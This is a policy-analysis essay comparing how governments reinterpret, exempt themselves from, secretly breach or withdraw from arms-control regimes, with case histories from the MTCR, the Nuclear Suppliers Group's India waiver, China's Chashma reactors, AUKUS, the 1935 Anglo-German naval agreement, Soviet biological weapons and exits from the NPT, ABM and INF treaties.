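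On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration decided unilaterally to treat selected Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Kimball (2020) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that the change affected the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, and that it followed years of lobbying by manufacturers.

The 2020 decision was barely an interpretation of the rule, because the definition of Category I mentions payload and range but not speed, and the State Department itself described the drones as Category I. France and Britain had at least produced a calculation that put the Black Shaheen under the limit. US officials defended their decision mainly with policy arguments about Chinese competition and changing technology, and no court would test those arguments.

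The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025 it gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners, but it retained the presumption of denial and continued to exclude factories. On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Officials now decide each case under the general policy on arms sales, without the presumption of denial. The United States later made a similar change to its licensing policy for H200 chips.

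The State Department told congressional committees that the change would open new markets. Kuramitsu (2025) reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that it could allow a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9 drones, the family that includes the Reaper, to proceed. But the United States had already approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March, according to Dent and Rumley (2025) in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, so a sale to Saudi Arabia would not prove that the September decision was necessary. The effect of such a change also depends on how it is implemented. Karako complains that the 2020 change brought delays and extra conditions because the State Department left the details to its nonproliferation offices.

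### An obsolete category or a bad precedent?

Defenders of the changes argue that the reasons for the category no longer hold. In 1987 the Soviet Scud was the only widely exported ballistic missile above the threshold. A country that wanted inaccurate missiles probably wanted nuclear warheads for them, so a missile programme was a useful warning sign. Precise guidance has since made missiles and drones effective with ordinary explosives, and many states now buy them to use that way.

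They also argue that American restraint sends buyers elsewhere. Dent and Rumley list Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq as American partners that bought Chinese drones. China attaches fewer conditions to its sales, so these purchases may hurt nonproliferation as well as American companies. Because any member can block a change to the guidelines, a government that thinks they are outdated has to keep applying them, leave the group or act alone.

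There is better evidence that the United States has lost drone sales to China than to Turkey, the other competitor that American officials name. Turkey has been a member of the MTCR since 1997. Karako points out that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in February 2022, which he attributes to MTCR restrictions. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I threshold. Apart from the United States, the Congressional Research Service names only China and the United Arab Emirates as reported exporters of Category I drones. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center argued in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I does not restrict. Relaxing the Category I restrictions would do little to win those sales.

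Critics worry mainly about the precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise doing the same for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies increasingly use such missiles in ordinary warfare too. In 2025 CSIS's Karako extended the reasoning to missiles much as Van Diepen had warned, calling the September decision insufficient and proposing a presumption of approval for missile exports to close allies. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and other close partners. The government has not yet extended its drone policy to missiles.

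Critics also expect other suppliers to follow the American example. China agreed in 1992 to observe the guidelines without becoming a member, and it could now use American arguments to defend its own drone sales. But China was reportedly selling such drones already, so it would be hard to tell whether the precedent had changed its behaviour.

Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the changes defeat the purpose of the guidelines, which is to prevent the spread of delivery systems for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that buyers would convert drones into cruise missiles. Members must still presume that they will deny an export when they judge that it is intended to deliver such weapons. Critics argue that the United States weakened both the letter and the purpose of the guidelines. Defenders argue that it departed from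 the letter but kept to the purpose, which is the opposite of evasion.

### Comparing the two cases

Neither rule had an outside judge, and the United States announced both reinterpretations publicly. The cases differ more in the rules' wording and penalties, and in the competition.

| Question | ABM Treaty, 1985–93 | MTCR guidelines, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|
| What did reinterpretation offer over obeying, breaching or leaving? | The option of later tests in space, while Soviet missile defences stayed under the treaty's limits | Easier drone sales, while other members' missile exports stayed under the guidelines |
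| How much room did the wording leave? | A good deal, through Agreed Statement D | Little in the definition of Category I, but each government applies the guidelines itself |
| Could an outside judge decide? | No | No |
| Would others notice? | Yes, McFarlane announced it on television | Yes, the State Department published it |
| What were the penalties? | Opposition from allies and limits on SDI funding | Criticism, but no penalty within the regime |
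| Did non-members compete? | No, the two superpowers were each other's main rivals | Yes, especially China |

The most effective resistance to the broad reading of the ABM Treaty came from inside the United States. The treaty needed the Senate's consent, so senators could object that the president was changing what they had approved. They also had influence over the budget. The MTCR guidelines never went to the Senate for consent. Some members of Congress criticised the 2020 decision, but the 2025 bill would go further than the administration has. In terms of the worked game, Congress made reinterpreting the treaty less attractive and may make reinterpreting the guidelines more attractive.

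This suggests that a binding treaty is harder to reinterpret, but two cases cannot prove it. The Soviet Union could have responded to American defences by building more missiles, while most MTCR partners are American allies with little reason to retaliate over drones. By 1993 the Soviet Union had dissolved and a new president had different priorities for missile defence. Any of these could explain the return to the narrow reading, even if the treaty's legal status played no part. Both reinterpretations were also American and public, so they show little about how China or Russia reads its commitments, and nothing about how often governments adopt a convenient reading without announcing it.

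### How justifications weaken a rule

Duroy argues that the longer-term effect of a legal justification on a rule depends on how other states and courts respond. The rule usually keeps its content if they decisively reject the justification, but if they argue without settling the matter, it becomes less precise and other states can exploit the doubt. Her example is the American claim, after the attacks of September 2001, to a right of self-defence against armed groups on other states' territory. Some governments endorsed the claim and others did not, and decades later the limits of self-defence are still unclear.

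A state can also weaken a rule by offering no legal justification for its actions. When the United States killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul in 2022, President Biden did not claim that the strike was lawful under international law. Other governments, except the Taliban, praised the strike or kept quiet. Duroy argues that such episodes make a rule look optional.

Courts can make unilateral reinterpretation worse if they defer to governments. After Edward Snowden revealed mass electronic surveillance in 2013, European governments repeatedly told judges that their programmes were lawful and necessary. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle and set an eight-part test that mainly assesses legal frameworks and safeguards. In Duroy's view, a government can now pass the test on paper while doing much of what the right to privacy was supposed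 to prevent.

Although Duroy writes only about intelligence, the ABM dispute fits her account fairly well. For eight years nobody could be sure what the United States thought Article V prohibited, and then it returned fully to the narrow reading. The Soviet government, NATO allies and the Senate had all rejected the broader one, and no American test programme depended on it.

The MTCR has had less protection against reinterpretation, because U.S. officials offered little legal argument for partners to refute and acted on the new policy instead of holding it in reserve. If partners copy the American approach, it will become an accepted, more permissive standard. If they object without resolving the matter, suppliers will no longer agree on what Category I means for drones.

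Each American decision has also made the next one easier to defend. The 2020 policy still had a speed limit, but in a panel discussion published as CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), Karako described the 2025 policy as treating all drones as aircraft. The State Department presented the 2025 policy as advancing the 2020 reforms and complementing the Biden administration's changes, so it was using exceptions made by presidents of both parties to justify a wider one.

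## Case histories: exemptions and side agreements for chosen partners

A government that wants to loosen a rule for one partner can ask the whole group for an exemption or make a deal without the group's consent. The United States asked the group when it wanted to sell nuclear technology to India. China did not ask before selling Pakistan two more reactors, nor did Britain before agreeing in 1935 that Germany could exceed the naval limits of the Treaty of Versailles. The plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines is harder to classify because it relies on a permission in the standard nuclear inspection agreement that no state has yet used.

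### The American bargain with India

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting states responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. As Brockmann describes, the group's early guidelines listed items whose export triggered safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. In 1992 the group began requiring buyers of those items to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The rule exempts the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. India, which never joined the NPT, is not one of them, so it could meet the condition only by giving up its weapons.

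In a joint statement with Prime Minister Manmohan Singh on 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change the international rules. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and to open the civilian ones to inspection. The two governments agreed to this before consulting the suppliers, so any supplier that later refused would be opposing both of them.

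The US Atomic Energy Act barred major nuclear exports to countries such as India unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive that condition for India. The waiver would end if India tested another nuclear weapon.

In 2006 India had 22 power reactors, built or under construction. Its separation plan that year offered 14 for inspection, six of which were already under safeguards or due to be. India exempted the other eight from inspection, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, and the reactors and processing plants of its weapons programme. It also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor was civilian.

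### How the suppliers agreed

The Nuclear Suppliers Group discussed an American draft of an exemption for India in Vienna in August 2008. After two days its members agreed only to meet again, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that wanted conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested a nuclear weapon. Since the group decides by consensus, any one of them could have blocked the exemption.

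The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group met again on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative* (2008), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, introduced it as a reiteration of the country's position on disarmament and non-proliferation. On 6 September the members adopted the exemption by consensus, as the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records.

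The campaign group WILPF accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had openly opposed the deal. WILPF deplored the outcome and is not a neutral witness. But the holdouts gave way within about two weeks for little more than a restatement of Indian policy, which is easier to explain if they were under pressure. A veto also becomes harder to use as other objectors give up, because the last one takes all the blame.

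The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India, *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets members sell the country reactors, fuel and related equipment for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. Exports of the most sensitive technology, for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, remain subject to the usual restraint. Members must tell each other at every annual meeting which transfers of listed nuclear items they have approved, and any member can call for consultations if it thinks circumstances require them.

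In return, the exemption cites steps that India "has voluntarily taken", though much of this was already Indian policy. India had agreed to safeguards on its civilian facilities and committed to an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It had also adopted export controls in line with the group's guidelines, promised not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, and continued its moratorium on nuclear tests.

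Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes that the exemption for India does not directly mention future nuclear tests. A test would undermine one of the commitments on which the exemption is based, and members would probably consult, but trade would not stop automatically. The Hyde Act is stricter, though it binds only the United States. If India tested, American companies might have to stop selling while Russian and French companies continued.

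### What the exemption did to the rule

Supporters could say that the deal put eight more reactors under inspection and brought a nuclear-armed state closer to the rules. Critics replied that imported uranium would help the weapons programme even if India never diverted any of it. Suppose a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors use 450, which leaves 50 for weapons. If it imports 300 tonnes for its inspected reactors, it has 350 tonnes of its own left for weapons. Inspectors would find no violation, because all the imported uranium would be in the inspected reactors' fuel supply.

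WILPF also claimed that the exemption violated the NPT. The treaty's text gives that claim little support, since Article III.2 requires safeguards on the exported material and equipment, not on everything the buyer owns. A decision of the NPT's 1995 review conference gave the critics a better argument. It called for safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities as a condition of new supply, but it was a political commitment, like the suppliers' guidelines.

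A Nuclear Suppliers Group member that sells fuel to India under the exemption is following the guidelines as the group changed them. The exemption is closer to amendment than to evasion, although the group changed the rule for only one buyer. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the decision as the end of India's decades of nuclear isolation. India has since joined the other three main supplier regimes, but not the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where membership also requires consensus.

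### Two more reactors for Pakistan

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already agreed to build two power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, the first under a 1991 agreement, according to NTI. Pakistan, like India, has nuclear weapons and does not accept safeguards on all its facilities. The group's guidelines exempt agreements that a supplier made before joining, so China could finish both reactors. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011) cites people present when China joined, who said that China had listed its remaining supply commitments and said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more power reactors.

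In early 2010 Hibbs saw a display panel showing two new Chashma reactors at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing. The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* reports that China's government later confirmed the plan and said it was based on a 2003 contract. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* says both governments presented the sale as a continuation of a 1985 accord. The difference matters because a general cooperation accord could cover almost any later reactor, whereas a contract covers only what the parties agreed to build.

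The United States considered the sale inconsistent with the commitments China had made on joining, and a report quoted by NDTV described the 2003 exemption as widely understood to cover only the first two reactors. American officials had earlier rejected a similar claim by Russia that a 1988 agreement to build reactors in India predated the 1992 rule. CASS, a Pakistani institute, quotes them as replying that the two sides had signed no official agreement and exchanged no money. Outsiders could not easily apply that test to China's claim without seeing the 2003 contract.

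At the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2010 meeting, several members asked China to explain its sale of reactors to Pakistan. According to Hibbs, Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that their exports would follow the group's guidelines. Members questioned China again in June 2011, and domain-b's *NSG clears Sino-Pak n-deal* (2011) reports that the sale went ahead. The reactors began supplying electricity in 2016 and 2017.

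China broke no treaty rule on exports, because the two reactors were under IAEA safeguards, as Article III.2 of the NPT requires. The dispute was about the guidelines, which are a political commitment. China complied with them if the earlier contract covered the new reactors. Otherwise, it departed from their wording and used the contract as an excuse. "Evasion" is the best description if the contract was broad enough to support China's claim but China had told the group it would not use it that way.

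### Did the India waiver encourage China?

Pakistan's foreign minister announced the new reactors in October 2008, about six weeks after the India waiver, which suggests a connection. Hibbs also reports that China had accepted the waiver while telling the group that it favoured "non-discrimination", and that Pakistan kept demanding the same nuclear trade rights as India. An opinion column by Rediff (2013) claims that Beijing openly linked its sales to the American deal, but the column is hostile to China and does not quote the officials concerned.

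There is also evidence that China would have sold the reactors anyway. It had been supplying Chashma since the 1990s, and NTI reports that analysts generally explain its help to Pakistan as a way to contain India. China was also offering very generous loans, and its share of the financing was 80 per cent of a $1.9 billion project, according to AFPC. China did not need the waiver as a precedent for using an old agreement, because Russia had already done so.

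China defended the sale by saying it had agreed to the new reactors in 2003. If so, it made the decision two years before the American bargain with India, and the waiver cannot have caused it. China therefore could not consistently use the 2003 contract to justify the sale and also blame the waiver. If the contract covered only the first two reactors, however, the sale looks much more like a response to the waiver.

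The waiver probably did more to make the sale harder to oppose than to make China want it. In the worked game, it lowered the chance of punishment, because the United States could no longer defend the 1992 rule as one that applied to every country outside the NPT. China still avoided asking for a waiver for Pakistan and argued that it did not need one. Pakistan would have struggled to win consensus, because the network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

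### Submarines and paragraph 14

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security pact under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) describes a plan to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons. British and American submarine reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

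The NPT forbids Australia from acquiring nuclear weapons, but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement sets out a procedure for such use, with four main parts, and Australia's own agreement contains it as Article 14.

1. The state tells the IAEA that it intends to use nuclear material in a military activity that the NPT allows, and confirms that it has not promised to use that material only for peaceful purposes.
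2. It promises not to use the material for nuclear weapons while safeguards do not apply.
3. It agrees an arrangement with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which normal safeguards stop. They must resume when the material returns to peaceful use.
4. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive secret information about it.

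A state could remove uranium for a bomb while inspectors had no normal access to it. The AUKUS partners have tried to make this difficult. TRT World's *Australia signs deal with US, UK to exchange nuclear secrets under AUKUS* reports that their transfer agreement provides for nuclear material to arrive in "complete, welded power units". Australia has also undertaken not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. To make a weapon, it would have to cut open a reactor unit and process the fuel in a plant it does not have.

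Australia asked to begin negotiating its Article 14 arrangement in March 2023, according to InDepthNews. By June 2026 Australia and the IAEA were discussing how to account for the nuclear material and inspect the new sites. The IAEA had already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. In September 2026 the two sides had still not agreed on an arrangement. Under the partners' transfer agreement, no nuclear material can reach Australia until Australia and the IAEA agree on one.

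### Objections and replies

China objects to both the transfer and the way the IAEA is handling it. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned of serious proliferation risks and claimed that AUKUS conflicts with the South Pacific's nuclear-free-zone treaty. China has repeatedly put the subject on the agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency.

The partners replied in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the drafters of the NPT had foreseen naval reactors. They said the treaty sets no limit on enrichment if the transfer is not for nuclear weapons and respects safeguards obligations. They also promised to submit the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board would vote on it or just take note.

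The partners have the stronger case on the text. Article III.2 of the NPT restricts supplies of nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only when they are "for peaceful purposes", and a submarine is not a peaceful purpose. Paragraph 14 governs what the recipient does with the material. A state that uses such a provision in good faith is complying, by Buzas's definition. Critics can still argue that the drafters permitted too much, since a treaty meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons lets a state take weapons-usable uranium out of normal inspection.

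The precedent is more worrying than the Australian programme itself. In 2021 the head of the IAEA said AUKUS could set a precedent for other countries seeking nuclear submarines (PINA, *IAEA chief*, 2021). In 2026 South Korea formally notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin Article 14 consultations (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). It aims to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. Brazil has been negotiating under a similar provision in its own safeguards agreement, for a submarine programme that began decades before AUKUS.

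South Korea plans to make its submarine fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Uranium at that level is much harder to turn into a bomb, but South Korea would have its own submarine fuel factory, which the Australian plan avoids. An arrangement built around sealed reactors would therefore not be enough for South Korea. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, has said Australia does not intend to create or impose a model for others.

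At the Board meeting on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador argued that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors the South Korean fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements. China is a rival of the countries involved and has an interest in delaying their submarines. Its procedural point still has some force, because the first arrangements will influence what later applicants expect, and the IAEA negotiates them in confidence. The AUKUS partners argue that every member has a right to that confidentiality.

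### Britain's naval deal with Germany

Side arrangements of this kind predate nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German navy to six battleships, six light cruisers, 12 destroyers and 12 torpedo boats, and banned submarines. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany would build an army far larger than the treaty allowed. Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned such unilateral changes the following month.

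On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed with Germany that the German fleet could grow to 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Germany could also build submarines, up to 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage at first and up to 100 per cent if it decided that circumstances required it. Germany's limit rose by 35,000 tons for every 100,000 tons that Britain added to its fleet.

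Britain concluded the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement without the consent of France or Italy, although both were parties to the Treaty of Versailles. The agreement would fail the test now in Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, because it affected the other parties' rights and undid a central limit. Unlike the suppliers' exemption for India, it was not authorized by the group whose rule it changed. It still had a large political effect, because France could hardly insist on the old limits after the strongest naval power in Europe had accepted higher ones.

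British ministers had a reasonable argument for the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935. Germany was already rearming, and it launched its first new submarine three days before the agreement. Nobody was prepared to use force to stop it, so an agreed ceiling seemed better than none, especially as Britain also had to plan for a war with Japan. But German shipyards needed years to build up to the ceiling of 35 per cent of British tonnage, and the fleet was still well below that level when war began in 1939, so the ceiling did little to limit German construction. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, after Germany had used it for almost four years to build ships that the Treaty of Versailles prohibited.

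### Adding agreements to change old ones

The political scientist Tonya Putnam uses the term "strategic augmentation" for adding international agreements to change what existing ones require. A state that cannot get a treaty amended may find one partner willing to sign a new agreement that interferes with the treaty. The treaty's text stays the same, but the partner now has a second obligation or permission to cite against it.

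The American non-surrender agreements are a clear example, because the Rome Statute required the Court to take certain other agreements into account. The 1935 naval agreement worked without such a clause. In the Indian case, the United States combined a change in its own law, India's agreement with the IAEA and the suppliers' exemption, and none of these would have been enough alone. Chashma fits the thesis less well, because China used an older agreement to limit a newer commitment.

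A side agreement can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. The AUKUS transfer agreement forbids deliveries until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, which is stricter than the wording of the NPT. If the states that relied on the old rule did not agree to the change, that is a better warning sign than the existence of a side agreement.

| Question | India waiver, 2008 | Chashma 3 and 4 | AUKUS | Anglo-German agreement, 1935 |
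|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the deal offer over obeying, breaching or leaving? | Trade with India, while the rule still applied to other buyers | A sale without a vote that China would probably have lost | Nuclear-powered submarines, with Australia still in the NPT | For Germany, a larger fleet with British consent. For Britain, a ceiling on a fleet it expected anyway |
| How much room did the wording leave? | Little, so the United States needed an exemption | Some, through the exemption for earlier agreements | A good deal, through paragraph 14 | Almost none |
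| Could an outside judge decide? | No | No | No court is involved, but the IAEA must agree the arrangement | An international court existed, but nobody took the deal to it |
| Would others notice? | Yes, the group published it | Yes, but they could not check the contract | Yes, but the IAEA talks are confidential | Yes, Britain published it |
| What were the penalties? | None, because the group had consented | Questions at annual meetings | Chinese objections at the Board | French and Italian resentment |
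| Did non-members compete? | No, the main reactor exporters were members | No, for the same reason | No | Japan, which the limits on Germany did not bind, was building up its navy |

In the Indian and Pakistani nuclear cases, members wanted to sell to a partner or strengthen it against a rival, so competition from outsiders cannot explain what they did. Requiring everyone's consent also gave less protection than it seemed to. Suppliers that opposed the India waiver had a veto and did not use it, while China avoided the veto by denying that it needed permission. If the Compute Treaty allowed exemptions only by consensus, a powerful party could try to get opponents not to use their veto, or it could claim that it didn't need an exemption. The drafters could make such a claim harder by requiring each party to list its existing agreements when it joined and denying an exemption to any agreement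 left off the list.

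## Case histories: secret breach and withdrawal

A government that finds a rule inconvenient can also break it in secret or leave the agreement. Cases of evasion cannot show when governments prefer those options, because every government in those cases chose evasion. The best-known examples of secret breach and withdrawal come from arms treaties. These treaties are binding, so a state that wants to leave has to give formal notice.

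### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Its members have exchanged information about their research every year since 1987, but only as a political commitment.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a new Soviet programme, which would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more effective as weapons, to between 1969 and 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union initially opposed a separate ban on biological weapons but changed its position in 1971. It then negotiated the final text of the treaty with the United States while preparing to violate it. The treaty took effect in 1975,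 and President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop in 1992, so the breach lasted about 17 years, or longer if his order was not fully obeyed.

Five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked on Soviet biological weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Their cover included civilian ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical complex. Zilinskas says officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

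The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of running such a programme in 1984 but had little idea of its size. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, the year Yeltsin admitted the violation.

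Nobody can say whether Soviet leaders wanted to exploit American restraint or thought they were keeping up with a rival that was also cheating, because the archives are still closed. The United States had closed its own programme in 1969, but the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work continued. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew this was false. In the late 1960s the United States had run a covert deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that this may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, saw weapons as a way to get money for backward Soviet biology.

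The Soviet Union could have tried evasion, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows biological agents that are justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. Russian officials have since claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, but that claim would have been hard to defend for a programme of this size if outsiders had been able to examine it.

### German training on Soviet soil

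After the First World War, Germany moved some of its forbidden military work to the Soviet Union. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from making or importing poison gas and tanks and from keeping an air force. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, but they had no access to the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty. In the 1920s, German and Soviet units trained together at Tomka, near the Volga, in exercises that Zilinskas says involved chemical weapons. German pilots and tank crews trained at other Soviet sites.

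Moving the work abroad put it out of the inspectors' reach. This resembles relocation, but it was a breach because the Treaty of Versailles also forbade Germany to send military missions to other countries.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Krasnoyarsk radar broke Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty because it stood far inland and faced northeast across Soviet territory instead of outward. It was about 146 metres long and 88 metres wide, according to a press report in CIA's *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. American satellites could see the radar, so the Soviet government could hide only its purpose.

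Soviet officials knew that the public explanation, space tracking, was false. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI(b). In August 1988 a senior Soviet diplomat privately accepted that the radar was in the wrong place and offered to remove everything except its space-tracking functions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle it and threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

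Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally called the radar an "open violation" in October 1989. He said the admission would help to complete an agreement on strategic arms and entitle Moscow to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England (*Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Los Angeles Times, 1989).

| Question | Soviet biological weapons | German sites | Krasnoyarsk radar |
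|---|---|---|---|
| What did secrecy or denial offer over obeying, evading or leaving? | New weapons, without giving the United States a reason to resume its own programme | Training without a confrontation with the Allies | An inland radar, with American defences still under the treaty |
| How much room did the wording leave? | Some, for defensive research | Little | Little on location, more on the radar's purpose |
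| Could an outside judge decide? | No. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto | The Allies supervised the treaty themselves | No |
| Would others notice? | Only in part, until scientists defected | Inspectors could not visit | Yes |
| What were the penalties? | None that stopped it while it was secret | Allied pressure, if discovered | No new arms agreements |
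| Did non-members compete? | China stayed outside until 1984 | The limits bound Germany but not its neighbours | No |

### Leaving with notice

The NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty have almost the same exit clause. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and its notice must describe those events. The NPT requires three months' notice and the other two require six. Since the departing government decides for itself whether events meet this test, the other parties can insist on little more than the notice period.

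North Korea disputed when its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect. It had announced the withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it at the last moment, after a deal with the United States. In December 2002 it expelled the IAEA's inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003 it revived the 1993 withdrawal and declared it "automatic and immediate". The head of the IAEA replied that withdrawal takes three months. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003) reports the general view that it would take effect on 10 April.

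The North Korean government (2003) called its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty self-defence, blaming American threats and the "unreasonable behaviour" of the IAEA. It said it did not intend to produce nuclear weapons, but has since declared six nuclear tests. In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. State Department judges that North Korea was already violating the treaty when it left.

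Withdrawal also put inspections in doubt. The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains that North Korea's safeguards agreement lasts only while the country belongs to the NPT, though the State Department maintains that the safeguards obligations survived. The UN Security Council initially did little about the withdrawal. China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement, and China held up a critical statement.

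The United States left the ABM Treaty without any such dispute over the date. It first asked Russia to accept missile defence tests that the treaty prohibited, and gave notice of withdrawal when that failed (Los Angeles Times (2001)). In the notice, dated 13 December 2001, it gave as its reason that states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and that some of them had shown they were willing to attack the United States. The withdrawal took effect six months later, in June 2002. Putin (2001) accepted that the treaty allowed the withdrawal but called it a mistake.

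The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles under it. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001. Every year from 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a cruise missile later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own, which the United States rejected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

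On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty. The White House cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings that had failed to change Russian behaviour. The United States suspended its obligations the same day, citing Russia's breach, so it did not have to keep complying during the notice period. Russia suspended its own participation in response, and the treaty ended on 2 August. NATO governments fully supported the withdrawal, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) reports that neither side made a serious effort to save the treaty after President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave.

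| Question | North Korea and the NPT | United States and the ABM Treaty | United States and the INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did leaving offer over obeying, evading or breaching? | A claim to be free of inspections | Open testing and a national missile defence | The right to build the missiles it accused Russia of building |
| How much room did the wording leave? | Little on weapons | Little for the planned defence | Little on range, but the facts were in dispute |
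| Could an outside judge decide? | The IAEA could report to the Security Council, which was divided | No | No |
| Would others notice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What were the penalties? | Condemnation at first | Russian and European criticism | Russia became free of the limits too |
| Did non-members compete? | No, its main adversary was a member | Yes, the notice cited new missile threats | Yes, China could build such missiles |

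### When governments hide and when they leave

Most of these choices would make sense if governments hide a breach when the rule is clear and inspection is weak, reinterpret the rule when its text is vague, and leave when hiding fails and the rule is still a burden. The Soviet biological programme and the German sites fit the first pattern, and the American reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty in 1985 fits the second. North Korea fits the third, since it broke the NPT in secret and left when its relations with the inspectors collapsed.

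The Krasnoyarsk radar fits this pattern poorly, because the Soviet Union built it and defended it for years even though the rule was clear and the United States could see the radar. The Soviet Union may have expected a false explanation to be enough, at least until the United States made other agreements depend on resolving the issue.

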